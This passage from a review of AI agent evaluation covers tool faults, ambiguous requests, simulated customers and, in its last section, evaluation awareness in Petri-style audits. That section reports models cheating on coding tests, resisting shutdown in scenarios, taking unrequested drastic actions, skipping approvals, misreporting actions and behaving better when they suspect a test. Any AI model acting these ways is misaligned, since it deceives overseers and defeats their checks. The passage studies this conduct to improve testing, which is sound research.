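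The evidence on reasoning models appears contradictory. Kraishan compared three models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models treated faulty replies as a problem 9.3 points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered at about the same rate. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose by 8.3 points when they stopped agents from reasoning in text before acting, but the share of correct answers stayed the same.

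Both results can be right, because Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared different models. Kraishan also gave the judge only what the agent said after the tool's reply, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it was counted as not noticing. A reasoning model might respond to a fault by changing its plan without commenting on it, which would fit both differences he found.

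In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of model size more directly. They placed a fault injector between the agent and its MCP servers, and ran two OpenAI open-weight models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks. The full experiment had 1,350 runs. In the main comparison, 450 runs with faults averaged 3.23 out of 10 for task completion, compared with 8.08 for 450 matching runs without faults. Most agents still produced an answer when there were faults, but the answers were much worse.

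The larger model kept no greater share of its score when faults were injected, which Iannillo and colleagues summarize as "scale does not purchase fault tolerance". The evidence for that is weaker than the quote suggests. Without faults, the two models scored about the same on completed tasks (8.37 and 8.13), so the larger model wasn't much stronger on these tasks. The comparison is also uncertain enough that either model could have a modest advantage.

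None of these experiments covers the strongest current models. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, but only to grade the answers.

### The same error in different frameworks

A tool failure usually reaches the model as text, and the framework around the model decides where that text appears. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether this changes what the model does next. They separated errors by the right response, which was to repeat the call after a temporary failure, correct it if the error named a fix, or stop and tell the user if the agent lacked permission. They then presented the same failures to 13 open models in five ways:

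| Failed call | Added text |
|---|---|
| Kept in the conversation | None |
| Kept | One sentence of advice at the end of the tool's reply |
| Removed | A note describing the failure, with the same advice, normally added to the last user message |
| Kept | The same note in a new user message |
| Removed | The same note in a new user message |

When a temporary error stayed in the tool's reply, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. Removing the failed call made some Llama models keep going when they should have stopped. Keeping the failed call and adding a note in a new user message avoided that problem, but no single approach worked best for every model.

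Woo and colleagues used software that always gives the same output for the same input, so Kraishan's run-to-run variation doesn't affect these comparisons, and any difference in the next action came from the presentation. They didn't test whether the effects are the same when the model's outputs vary randomly, as they do in many deployed agents.

Woo and colleagues also tested the version with the new user message on longer tasks. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success after explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, it made no measurable difference. One possible reason is that there was little to improve. In Kraishan's baseline, final states after most of the faults already matched those of fault-free runs almost as often as fault-free runs matched each other.

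Google's agent kit has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, while OpenAI's kit turns the failure into a message that developers can customize. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues searched for controlled evaluations of such error handlers and found none.

Suppose a framework retries a failed call three times before reporting the failure to the model, and each retry has a 50% chance of success. Only one in eight of these failures would then reach the model. A test without that framework would exaggerate how much temporary errors hurt the agent. It would also miss the risk that retries repeat an action that already succeeded. If each attempt at `refund_item` goes through but its confirmation gets lost, the framework could refund the same item four times before reporting an error to the model.

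Iannillo and colleagues ran the same models and tasks in three agent frameworks: LangChain, OpenAI's, and the one from the benchmark MCP-Bench. After a failure, agents in the MCP-Bench framework usually tried a different tool, while agents in the other two stopped using tools more often than they tried again. Quality fell least in LangChain, but the difference was barely significant against MCP-Bench's framework (p = 0.048) and not significant against OpenAI's (p = 0.074). Agents in the MCP-Bench framework also met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 in LangChain, so better error handling may not explain LangChain's smaller loss.

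A fault test's result therefore applies to a model within a particular framework. A tester who wants the result to apply to a company's agent should keep the company's framework and inject faults at the tool server. Iannillo and colleagues' injector makes this possible because it requires no changes to the agent.

Frameworks can also give the model information about how to handle faults. Chen and colleagues added text to the agent's instructions listing substitute tools, rules for retrying, and estimates of how often agents recovered from each error. With faults, Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9% without retraining. The added text helped most with explicit service faults such as timeouts, but scores fell by 4.6 points when the fault was a silently wrong value.

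The recovery estimates came from runs in which Chen and colleagues injected faults, so they might not hold for a real service. But most of the benefit doesn't depend on the artificial fault rates. In a separate comparison, the estimates alone raised success by 1.7 points, while the tool list and rules alone raised it by 10.5.

### Where the fault mix comes from

How far an agent's pass rate drops depends heavily on how often the tester makes tools fail. Chen and colleagues tested several failure rates on the 402 retail tasks. Qwen3-4B, which passes about 64% without faults, passed 53.2% when 5% of calls failed, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. The loss was therefore about 11 points at the lowest failure rate and 43 at the highest. Their main results use the 40% rate, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real failure rates.

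How long a fault lasts also matters. In *OccuBench*, every fault clears on retry, whereas in Iannillo and colleagues' experiment, all but 9 of the 1,905 faults were permanent. An agent that always retries would therefore look sensible in the first test but waste time in the second. Permanent faults may also have made some tasks in the second test impossible. Scores fell by 97% on a task that relied on a live gaming service, but only by 19% on unit conversions, which a model can do without a tool.

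Among these studies, Iannillo and colleagues made the most serious attempt to base injected faults on real ones. They collected public discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects on GitHub and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 of them. Two researchers independently labeled a sample of 117 with high agreement. The injector drew its faults from the 13,824 failures with a clear type and duration. Of these, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or invalid outputs and 9.7% were delays or missing replies. Across all three types, 91.3% were permanent.

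These figures count the faults people report, which can differ from the faults agents encounter. Few people file a bug report about a timeout that clears in a second, so temporary faults are probably much more common than the reports suggest. A bug that affected one user may count as much as one that affected thousands. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge the bias and call their mix of faults a stress profile. The mix also leaves out truncated replies, which led to the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests.

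None of these studies calibrates its faults to production logs. Such logs could show what share of calls fail, how long failures last and whether they cluster. If the logs also covered the service's own database, they could show how often a request that timed out had still taken effect, and therefore how risky it is to retry a refund after a timeout.

Silent faults would be harder to calibrate even with complete logs. If `get_order` omits the lamp, the log records a successful call. Kraishan notes that the failures agents miss also don't appear on the error-rate dashboards operators watch. To estimate how often silent faults happen, a company would have to compare a sample of its tools' replies with the underlying data.

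## Ambiguous requests, tool names and arguments

Agents can also fail when every tool works, because a request or a tool's description can have more than one meaning. Ambiguity can enter the refund task in four places:

| What is ambiguous | Refund example | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | The order contains two lamps, and the customer asks for a refund on "the lamp" | Refunding the lamp that works |
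| Which tool fits | The shop has `refund_item` and `refund_order`, both with the description "Refunds a purchase" | Refunding the kettle as well |
| What an argument means | `refund_item` takes an amount, but its description doesn't specify dollars or cents | Refunding 45 cents |
| What a tool costs or how long it takes | The customer wants the money quickly. `refund_item_fast` lists a wait of five days, and `refund_item` lists two | Choosing the tool with "fast" in its name |

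Only the customer knows which lamp she means. An agent can sometimes settle the other three by reading the descriptions closely, but only if the descriptions are accurate. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues collected bug reports about inaccurate descriptions. One tool server for the logging system Loki gave "1h ago" as the default for a time argument. Agents sent that text, but the server accepted "-1h" and rejected "1h ago". A language-model simulator working from the description would probably have accepted the call, so a test using it would have missed the problem. Even τ-bench had a faulty description, which said a tool searched for direct flights when it actually searched for flights with one stop.

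Vague tool descriptions also cause errors. A server for the Postgres database offered nine similar tools, and models picked the wrong one until developers added notes on when not to use each.

### What each kind of ambiguity costs

AgentRobustBench bases its 22 disturbances on these reports. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues first posted the benchmark as RobustBench-TC, in a paper titled *When Simulation Lies*. Its 199 tasks come from five existing benchmarks, and the disturbances produced 3,522 altered versions of them. Code compared each agent's call with the one correct call. The 21 models tested were mostly open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, plus OpenAI's o4-mini.

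Confusable tools mostly cost 10 to 20 percentage points, which puts them between noisy text (under 5) and the larger losses from runtime errors (about 30) and misleading metadata (about 40). These groups combine quite different tests. Averaging the detailed results over all 21 models gives the following losses for everything except runtime errors:

| Change | Refund example | Average loss in points |
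|---|---|---|
| Reworded request or description | "Money back for the lamp, please" | 2 or less |
| Typos in the request | "Refund the lmap" | 8 |
| Several similar tools added | `refund_order` beside `refund_item` | 9 |
| Second tool with the same name | Two tools called `refund_item` | 17 |
| Misleading cost or speed, neutral name | `refund_item_1` | 26 |
| Misleading cost or speed, suggestive name | `refund_item_fast` | 36 |
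| Correct tool has an abbreviated name | `ref_item` | 55 |

The test with two identically named tools is based on a bug report in which OpenAI's agent software froze when two servers registered the same tool name. No model could have prevented that by choosing better. AgentRobustBench instead measures whether the model sends the right arguments when one of the two descriptions is incomplete or wrong. The test with similar tools is closer to what Afsar found on real servers, and it lowers performance only about half as much.

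One model, MUA-RL-32B, did slightly better when a second tool had the same name. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra tool helped it tell the tools apart. But the score without changes covers all 199 tasks, while the tests with identical names and with misleading metadata leave out 51 tasks from one of the five benchmarks. The remaining tasks may have been easier for this model. The same mismatch makes the other losses in these two tests less exact.

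### Two scoring rules behind the largest losses

In the metadata tests, the user asks for a cheap or fast option, and each tool's description lists its cost or response time. The agent should follow the description, but a competing tool's name may end in "Budget" or "Fast" even though the tool is more expensive or slower. Models lost about 10 points more with these names than with a neutral ending such as "1", so the names influenced their choices even when the descriptions contradicted the names.

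The two tests with abbreviated names are harder to defend. In the published example, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The agent has a tool called `country_info.capital`, and the test adds a second one called `cou_info.cap`. Only the second counts as correct. The user expresses no preference about cost or speed, so choosing the clearly named tool seems reasonable, but it scores zero. Without these two tests, the average loss from misleading metadata falls from about 40 points to 31. For o4-mini, it falls from 33 to 13.

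The runtime tests have a similar problem. An agent gets credit only if it repeats the correct call after an error, even when the error is caused by invalid or expired credentials. Repeating the call wouldn't normally help, and a careful agent would ask the user for new credentials or explain the problem. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues describe the differences between error types as small, but in their detailed results the average loss is 15 points after a timeout, 43 after a rate limit error and 49 after rejected credentials. An agent that responds to a rate limit by deciding to wait before retrying also scores zero.

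If we leave out rejected credentials and rate limits, o4-mini loses about 10 points to runtime errors instead of 28. It loses 5 points to noisy text, 16 to confusable tools and 13 to metadata, so its losses are much more even than in the published results. The small open models still lose a lot to misleading names. But the claim that metadata and runtime errors are the worst problems depends partly on what the tests count as correct.

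Zhou, Yuan and colleagues also conclude that larger models aren't reliably more robust. Within the Qwen3 family, runtime errors lowered the score by 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 38 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the tests include none of the strongest current models, and the scoring could penalize a larger model that stops to ask questions more often.

### Training on altered tasks

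Robotics developers often vary a simulator's friction, lighting and other properties at random during training, so that the real world is more likely to resemble something the robot has already encountered. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues tried this approach, called domain randomization, with tools.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with an existing reinforcement learning recipe that rewards correct tool calls. They replaced the recipe's clean examples with 3,905 examples containing noisy text, confusable tools or misleading metadata, but no runtime errors. They then compared the result with the published model trained on clean examples.

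| Model | No changes | After runtime errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Trained on clean examples | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 points |
| Trained on altered examples | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 points |

The gap was 8.4 points, or about 27%, smaller for the model trained on altered examples than for the one trained on clean examples, even though neither had trained on runtime errors. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues attribute this to more persistent retrying. The model trained on clean examples failed 808 of the runs with errors, stopping without another call in 380 of them. The model trained on altered examples failed 702 and stopped without another call in about 240. Wrong calls rose slightly, from 428 to about 462, which also fits more frequent retrying.

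In the first row of the table, though, the gap before training is almost the same as the gap after training on altered examples. Clean training made the model worse at handling errors, and using altered examples mostly avoided that damage. The model trained on altered examples was still the most accurate of the three after errors, but it was only about 4 points more accurate than the model with neither kind of training.

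The scoring also rewards persistence. Two of the three largest improvements came after rate limits (12 points) and rejected credentials (11 points), which an immediate retry often doesn't fix with a real service. Persistence helps less when the retry also fails. In another test, the model trained with clean examples had 47.7% accuracy after a timeout that occurred once, but 14.6% when the timeout recurred for up to three calls.

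The training data and the tests were synthetic and involved no live tools, so the 27% measures transfer from one kind of artificial disturbance to another. A separate experiment showed a similar but smaller effect. Training on noisy text and confusable tools raised accuracy with misleading metadata from 18.8% to 23.0%, while a training set of the same size that included metadata examples raised it to 30.3%. The larger gain from training on the problem itself suggests that developers should find out which problems the live tools cause before choosing what to randomize.

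### How simulated customers remove ambiguity

In a single-turn test, an agent can't ask which lamp the customer means. In τ-bench and its successors, the simulated customer can answer, but it has the complete script and tends to give the details in clear, polite sentences.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared user simulators with people on the same tasks. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and a ZIP code. They had to try again after an error and were unsure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave its details in a full sentence and later confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in one message. It needed 3 turns, compared with 8 for the person.

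The totals show the same pattern. Of the messages people wrote, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages, and people did in 15.3% of theirs. People were also more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong, while simulators more often apologized or suggested another approach.

Some differences between simulated and human customers can make the agent's work harder. GPT-4o, playing the customer, expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, even where its script was clear. In a flight task, the agent told the simulated customer that a reservation was for a different trip from the one the customer had asked about, but the customer still agreed to add three bags to that reservation. A person doing the same task rejected a mistaken reservation and repeated that it was wrong. If the agent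 picks the wrong lamp, an agreeable simulated customer may let the refund go through where a real customer would stop it.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks of τ-bench. Three people did each task in separate batches, which gave 495 conversations. Everyone talked to the same agent, based on GPT-5.2, and then rated it in a survey. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

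To summarize how closely each simulator matched people, they defined a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 cover communication style, the way customers give information, clarification, and reactions to errors. Each is the average score of several measures. If a measure is *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*). For polite messages, 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people give a score of about 48.

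ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success rate differs between simulated and human customers. The researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty groups, took the absolute difference between the two success rates in each group, and averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Eval measures how closely the simulator's survey ratings match people's.

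| Component | People compared with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 |
| Agent's success, 100 × (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 71.2 |

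DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the 31 simulators on the index, but the index can mislead people testing agents because it counts writing style as much as the agent's success. GPT-4o's style was much less human than DeepSeek's, yet it predicted the agent's success better. The agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by 9.6 points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. For a tester who only wants to know how often an agent completes tasks, the calibration error is therefore a better first measure than the index.

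The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%, an overestimate of 14 points. It did worse with the four models trained to imitate people than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated scripts, so the agent's lower scores with them don't mean they are more realistic.

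The 63.6% may overestimate or underestimate real performance. Paid participants can forget details in their script that a real customer would be unlikely to forget, such as which lamp is broken. The researchers used a language-model judge to discard poor role-playing, but it can't have caught every mistake. They also kept τ-bench's exact check of the database, which often disagreed with the participants. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Neither the check nor the participants' judgment is fully reliable. For example, a participant may not notice that the agent changed the wrong record.

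Telling the simulator to act more like a person made some of its behavior more human but made the agent's success rate less accurate. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. It became less polite, which brought it closer to people, but it expressed uncertainty in 13% of messages, up from 7% before and compared with 6% for people. Its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

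### One simulator for many kinds of customers

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, tested fewer tasks with a more varied group of people. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the simulated customer, using all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% |
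| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% |

The range of nearly 9 points could make an agent seem clearly better than an identical one tested with another simulator. Sonnet 4.5 may play customers more competently, or its training data may have included the τ-bench tasks. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

For the human tests, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. They defined the levels by how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups.

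The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with the simulator, where the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. These averages differ by only about 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it succeeded in three of five runs with the simulator, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people.

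Some of this may be luck in the original five runs, since a task that failed five times can still succeed on a sixth attempt. With only three tasks per level, one badly written script can noticeably change a level's results. A simulated customer that consistently mishandles its script could also make a feasible task look impossible, which is plausible given the errors that Barres and colleagues found in simulated customers.

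The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%). The difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (33.4% compared with 52.1%), although one of those two groups had only 22 participants. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

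A single simulated customer can't reveal such differences, because it produces one success rate for everybody. A shop that relied on this rate might approve a refund agent that meets the target on average but fails one group of customers much more often.

| | Zhou, Sun and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks done by people | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail |
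| Participants | 451 in the United States | About 40 in most of nine groups, four countries |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% in the United States |
| Success with simulators | Up to 77.8% | 50% on the same 18 tasks |

The success rates in the two columns aren't comparable because both the agents and the tasks differ. The studies show that scores from simulated customers can be wrong, but not whether the ranking of agents changes, because each study tested only one agent with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators first, then having people do a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

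### Scoring a task when the agent should ask

Suppose an order contains two lamps and the customer asks for a refund on "the lamp". The agent should ask which one is broken. If the test ends there, the database is unchanged, as it would be if the agent had done nothing. If the test continues, the correct final state depends on the customer's answer. A tester can write that answer into the customer's script so that only one final state is correct, but an agent that guesses the right lamp without asking also passes.

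Such guesses can account for most of the passes. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that use websites while receiving images from a first-person camera, and some of its tasks don't make clear which item the user means. Four models passed 78 of 112 runs on these tasks. The researchers reviewed the passes and found that in 69, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose one. The agent had received a clarifying answer in 3 passes and had enough evidence without asking in 3 more, and the last 3 were unclear. Random guessing between two items would succeed only about half the time, so the right item was probably often the one an agent would pick by default.

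Testers could detect guessing by running each ambiguous request twice with different hidden intentions. In one run the customer means the tall lamp, and in the other the short one. An agent that always picks the tall lamp passes only one run, and an agent that picks at random passes both a quarter of the time. An agent that asks and uses the answer can pass both. Each run still has one correct final state, but the agent can't determine it from the request alone.

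Another approach scores the decision to ask separately from the refund. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) labels each task as fully specified or underspecified and checks whether the agent asked a clarifying question at any point. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that came in underspecified tasks, and recall is the share of underspecified tasks in which it asked. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

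For example, suppose 40 of 100 refund requests are underspecified. An agent asks for clarification on 50 of the 100, including 30 of the underspecified ones. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 75% and its F1 is 67%. An agent that always asks has a precision of 40%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 57%. Its F1 isn't much worse, although it would annoy most customers. Reporting precision separately shows that it asks too often.

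A yes-or-no label also treats all missing information alike. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) uses three classes based on what happens if the agent doesn't ask. A missing order number might make the refund impossible (outcome-critical). Not knowing which lamp is broken can lead to a valid refund for the wrong one (divergent). A missing payment method doesn't matter if the customer has only one on file (benign). Asking is useful in the first two cases but wastes the customer's time in the third.

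Models differ widely in how often they ask for clarification. In the same work, three models had a tool for asking the user during underspecified office tasks, and each ran for 100 sessions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A test hides this difference if it accepts lucky guesses, and it penalizes the model that asks most if nobody is there to answer. Testers can also create ambiguity with real tools by removing information from the request and leaving the tools unchanged, as in another 36 of the underspecified tasks, which use the real servers from *MCP-Atlas*.

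An agent can also ask the wrong question. *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents, has experts list the points that a clarifying question should cover and measures how many the agent's questions address. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) checks whether each question is right and whether the agent then uses the answer to make progress. If an agent asks 10 questions, 8 of them right, and makes progress after 5 of those 8, it scores 80% for asking the right questions and 50% for making progress. A gap between these scores would reveal an agent that asks which lamp is broken, is told it's the tall one, and refunds the short one. But both measures count only the times the agent asked, so an agent that asks one good question, uses the answer, and guesses everywhere else can score 100% on both.

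All these tests need someone to answer the agent's questions, which raises the problem of simulated customers again. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet asks the questions, answers them and grades the conversation against a fully specified version of the request. Another copy of the same model may understand an agent's question more easily than a customer would, and the grader may overlook the same gaps as the agent.

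*AM-Bench* (2026) scores clarifying questions without simulating the user's reply. If an agent asks for information it needs, the run gets the average score of three runs in which the same model, with the same surrounding software, had the complete request from the start. For example, if the agent refunded the right lamp in two of those three runs, the run with the question scores 2/3. This assumes that the customer would supply everything that was missing and that the agent would use it as well as if it had been in the original request. A question counts even if the agent doesn't wait for a reply, so an agent that asks which lamp is broken and refunds one before the customer answers would get the same credit as one that waits.

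## Agents that notice the environment is artificial

A simulated customer who is too polite, or a tool that contradicts its last reply, can distort an agent's score and also reveal to the agent that it is in a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It matters most for tests of conduct, which check whether an agent deceives people, cheats on its task or exceeds its permissions, because an agent can pass them just by behaving well while it thinks someone is watching. Tests of skill are less affected, since an agent that recognizes one still needs the skill to pass.

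Suppose a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $40, but `refund_item` doesn't enforce the rule, and a customer wants a refund for a broken $45 lamp. An agent that suspects a test of obedience might ask the manager during the test but skip the approval in a real shop, so the test would wrongly clear it. An agent that thinks the whole shop is fake might skip the approval because no real money will move, so the test would make it look worse than it is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, call the second case simulation awareness and measure it separately, because the two kinds of awareness bias results in opposite directions.

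### One model testing another

Many tests of conduct use Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025. A tester writes a short description of a scenario. A language model called the auditor then writes the system prompt and tool definitions, plays the user, and makes up a reply to each tool call. The tested model, called the target, acts as if the tools were real. A third model then reads the transcript and scores the target's conduct. Petri is therefore a language-model simulator that also puts the target in situations where it might misbehave.

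The simplest measure of awareness is how often the target mentions that it may be in a test. This misses targets that notice but don't mention it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead use the realism win rate. They pair an audit transcript with each of *N* transcripts from real use and ask a judge model which of the two is more realistic. If the judge picks the audit *k* times, then

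realism win rate = *k* / *N*.

If the judge picks the audit as the real one in 5 of 25 pairs, the audit scores 20%. A judge that can't tell the difference would do so half the time, so the natural target is 50%, not 100%.

The judge has an easier job than the target because it knows that exactly one of the two transcripts is a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the target's unprompted remarks as a lower bound on its awareness and the judge's success as closer to an upper bound.

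The win rate also depends on the judge. When Ahlqvist and colleagues had each target model judge its own audits, ordinary Petri audits had a win rate of 66% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3% with Claude Opus 4.7. Haiku picked the fake transcripts as real more often than the real ones, so it misjudged what real use looks like. Win rates from different judges therefore can't be compared directly.

### What gives a test away

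Some clues are in the data. A customer might be called Jane Doe and live at 123 Main Street, or every order might be complete and free of typos. Others appear only during the run, such as a refund that disappears when the agent checks the order again.

Kissane and colleagues examined the clues their judge cited when it correctly identified an audit. These included overly clean transcripts, unrealistic user behavior, artificial pressure on the agent, and inconsistent tool results. Giving the auditor real code made the first three less common but inconsistent tool results slightly more common, probably because a real codebase is harder for a simulator to keep track of.

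The task can also show an agent that it is being tested, however good the tools are. In one scenario, the target learns that a newer model will replace it and has a chance to block its shutdown. Even with real system prompts and tool definitions, the win rate was close to 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%.

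*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes a related experiment, in which the auditor had a tool that imitates how people write to chatbots. The audits tested whether the target flattered or humored users in vulnerable situations. With the tool, the win rate for the user's first message rose from 23% to 47%, but the win rate for whole audits didn't improve. The judge still noticed that the conversations followed a neat narrative arc and dealt with harmful subjects.

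The neat arc is a useful sign of a test, because the judge rarely mentioned it when it mistook a real conversation for one. Harmful subjects are a less reliable sign, because they also made the judge suspicious in real conversations. Kissane and colleagues likewise found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 harmful requests from real users, both models mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their responses. An agent can therefore mistake a real situation for a test, especially when something serious is at stake.

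### Making audits harder to recognize

Kissane and colleagues used five scenarios about cheating in programming to test whether real materials help. In each scenario, a user asks the target to fix a bug so that a failing test passes, and tells it not to change the test. The test contains a condition that no fix can satisfy, so the target can only make it pass by cheating. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and the real transcripts were 25 of the first author's coding sessions.

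The average win rate was 4.6% with ordinary Petri and 32.8% when the auditor could use a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly. It rose slightly with an older target, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the uncertainty was large.

This is only partly reassuring, because each condition had 50 audits, so a change of 10 percentage points would usually go unnoticed. The judge still recognized about two-thirds of the audits. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is nearly certain it is in deployment, and these audits probably never made it that certain.

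In September 2026, Ahlqvist and colleagues added two techniques. The first, critique refinement, improves each message or tool reply before the target receives it:

1. The auditor drafts four versions.
2. A copy of the target model criticizes each version, and the auditor revises it. This happens twice, and after each revision the copy compares the old and new versions and keeps the more realistic one.
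3. The copy compares the four survivors in a knockout bracket, and the audit continues with the winner.

The second technique, DISH, runs the target inside the software developers use it with, such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are real, but the auditor still makes up the tool replies. The table shows the win rate before and after each technique.

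| Target and judge | Critique refinement, 149 scenarios | DISH, 24 coding scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% | 9% → 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% | 2% → 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% | 0.1% → 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% | 1% → 3% |

The relative gains are large, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still recognized more than 90% of audits. For DISH, only the gains on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are statistically significant. In coding scenarios, combining the two techniques gave the highest win rate for every target, but GPT-5.5's win rate was still only 9%.

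Part of the problem is that most of these scenarios are dramatic. Some, for instance, offer the target a chance to copy itself elsewhere. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore also started audits from the first message of 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. Although the task was now the same in both, neither technique on its own reached 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the simulated replies must still have contained clues.

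Each round of refinement to make an audit more realistic also tends to move the audit further from what it was supposed to test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its scenario fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1.

### Why misbehavior can rise or fall

If agents had been misbehaving less because they noticed they were being tested, more realistic audits should reveal more misconduct. They did in a variant of critique refinement with 11 rounds of revision. The table shows a judge model's average scores, from 0 to 100.

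| Target | Mentioned a possible test | Concerning behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 |

The change for Opus 4.7 is within the noise. In the main experiment, concerning behavior also rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5. With DISH alone, it fell slightly for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

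Lower awareness probably doesn't explain the drop for GPT-5.5, because it had rarely mentioned a test before, although the judge couldn't always see its reasoning. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the content of the audits. Refinement made the audits longer, more gradual and less blatant. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in ordinary audits was drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter, and couldn't reach anyone else. The realistic audits never created that situation, so GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

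Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests in ordinary audits but complied when the auditor placed the same harm inside routine work. Opus 4.8 more often skipped required approvals or reported actions it hadn't performed. Longer audits gave it more opportunity to do so, and the more realistic system prompt had introduced some of those approvals.

These experiments therefore changed both how real the audit looked and what it tempted the target to do. The same problem affects Gram, an auditing tool for agents based on Google's Gemini models. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage in Gram close to zero, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from realism. The cheating experiment by Kissane and colleagues isolates the effect of realism better because the temptation stayed the same, but it covers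 one type of cheating and mainly one model.

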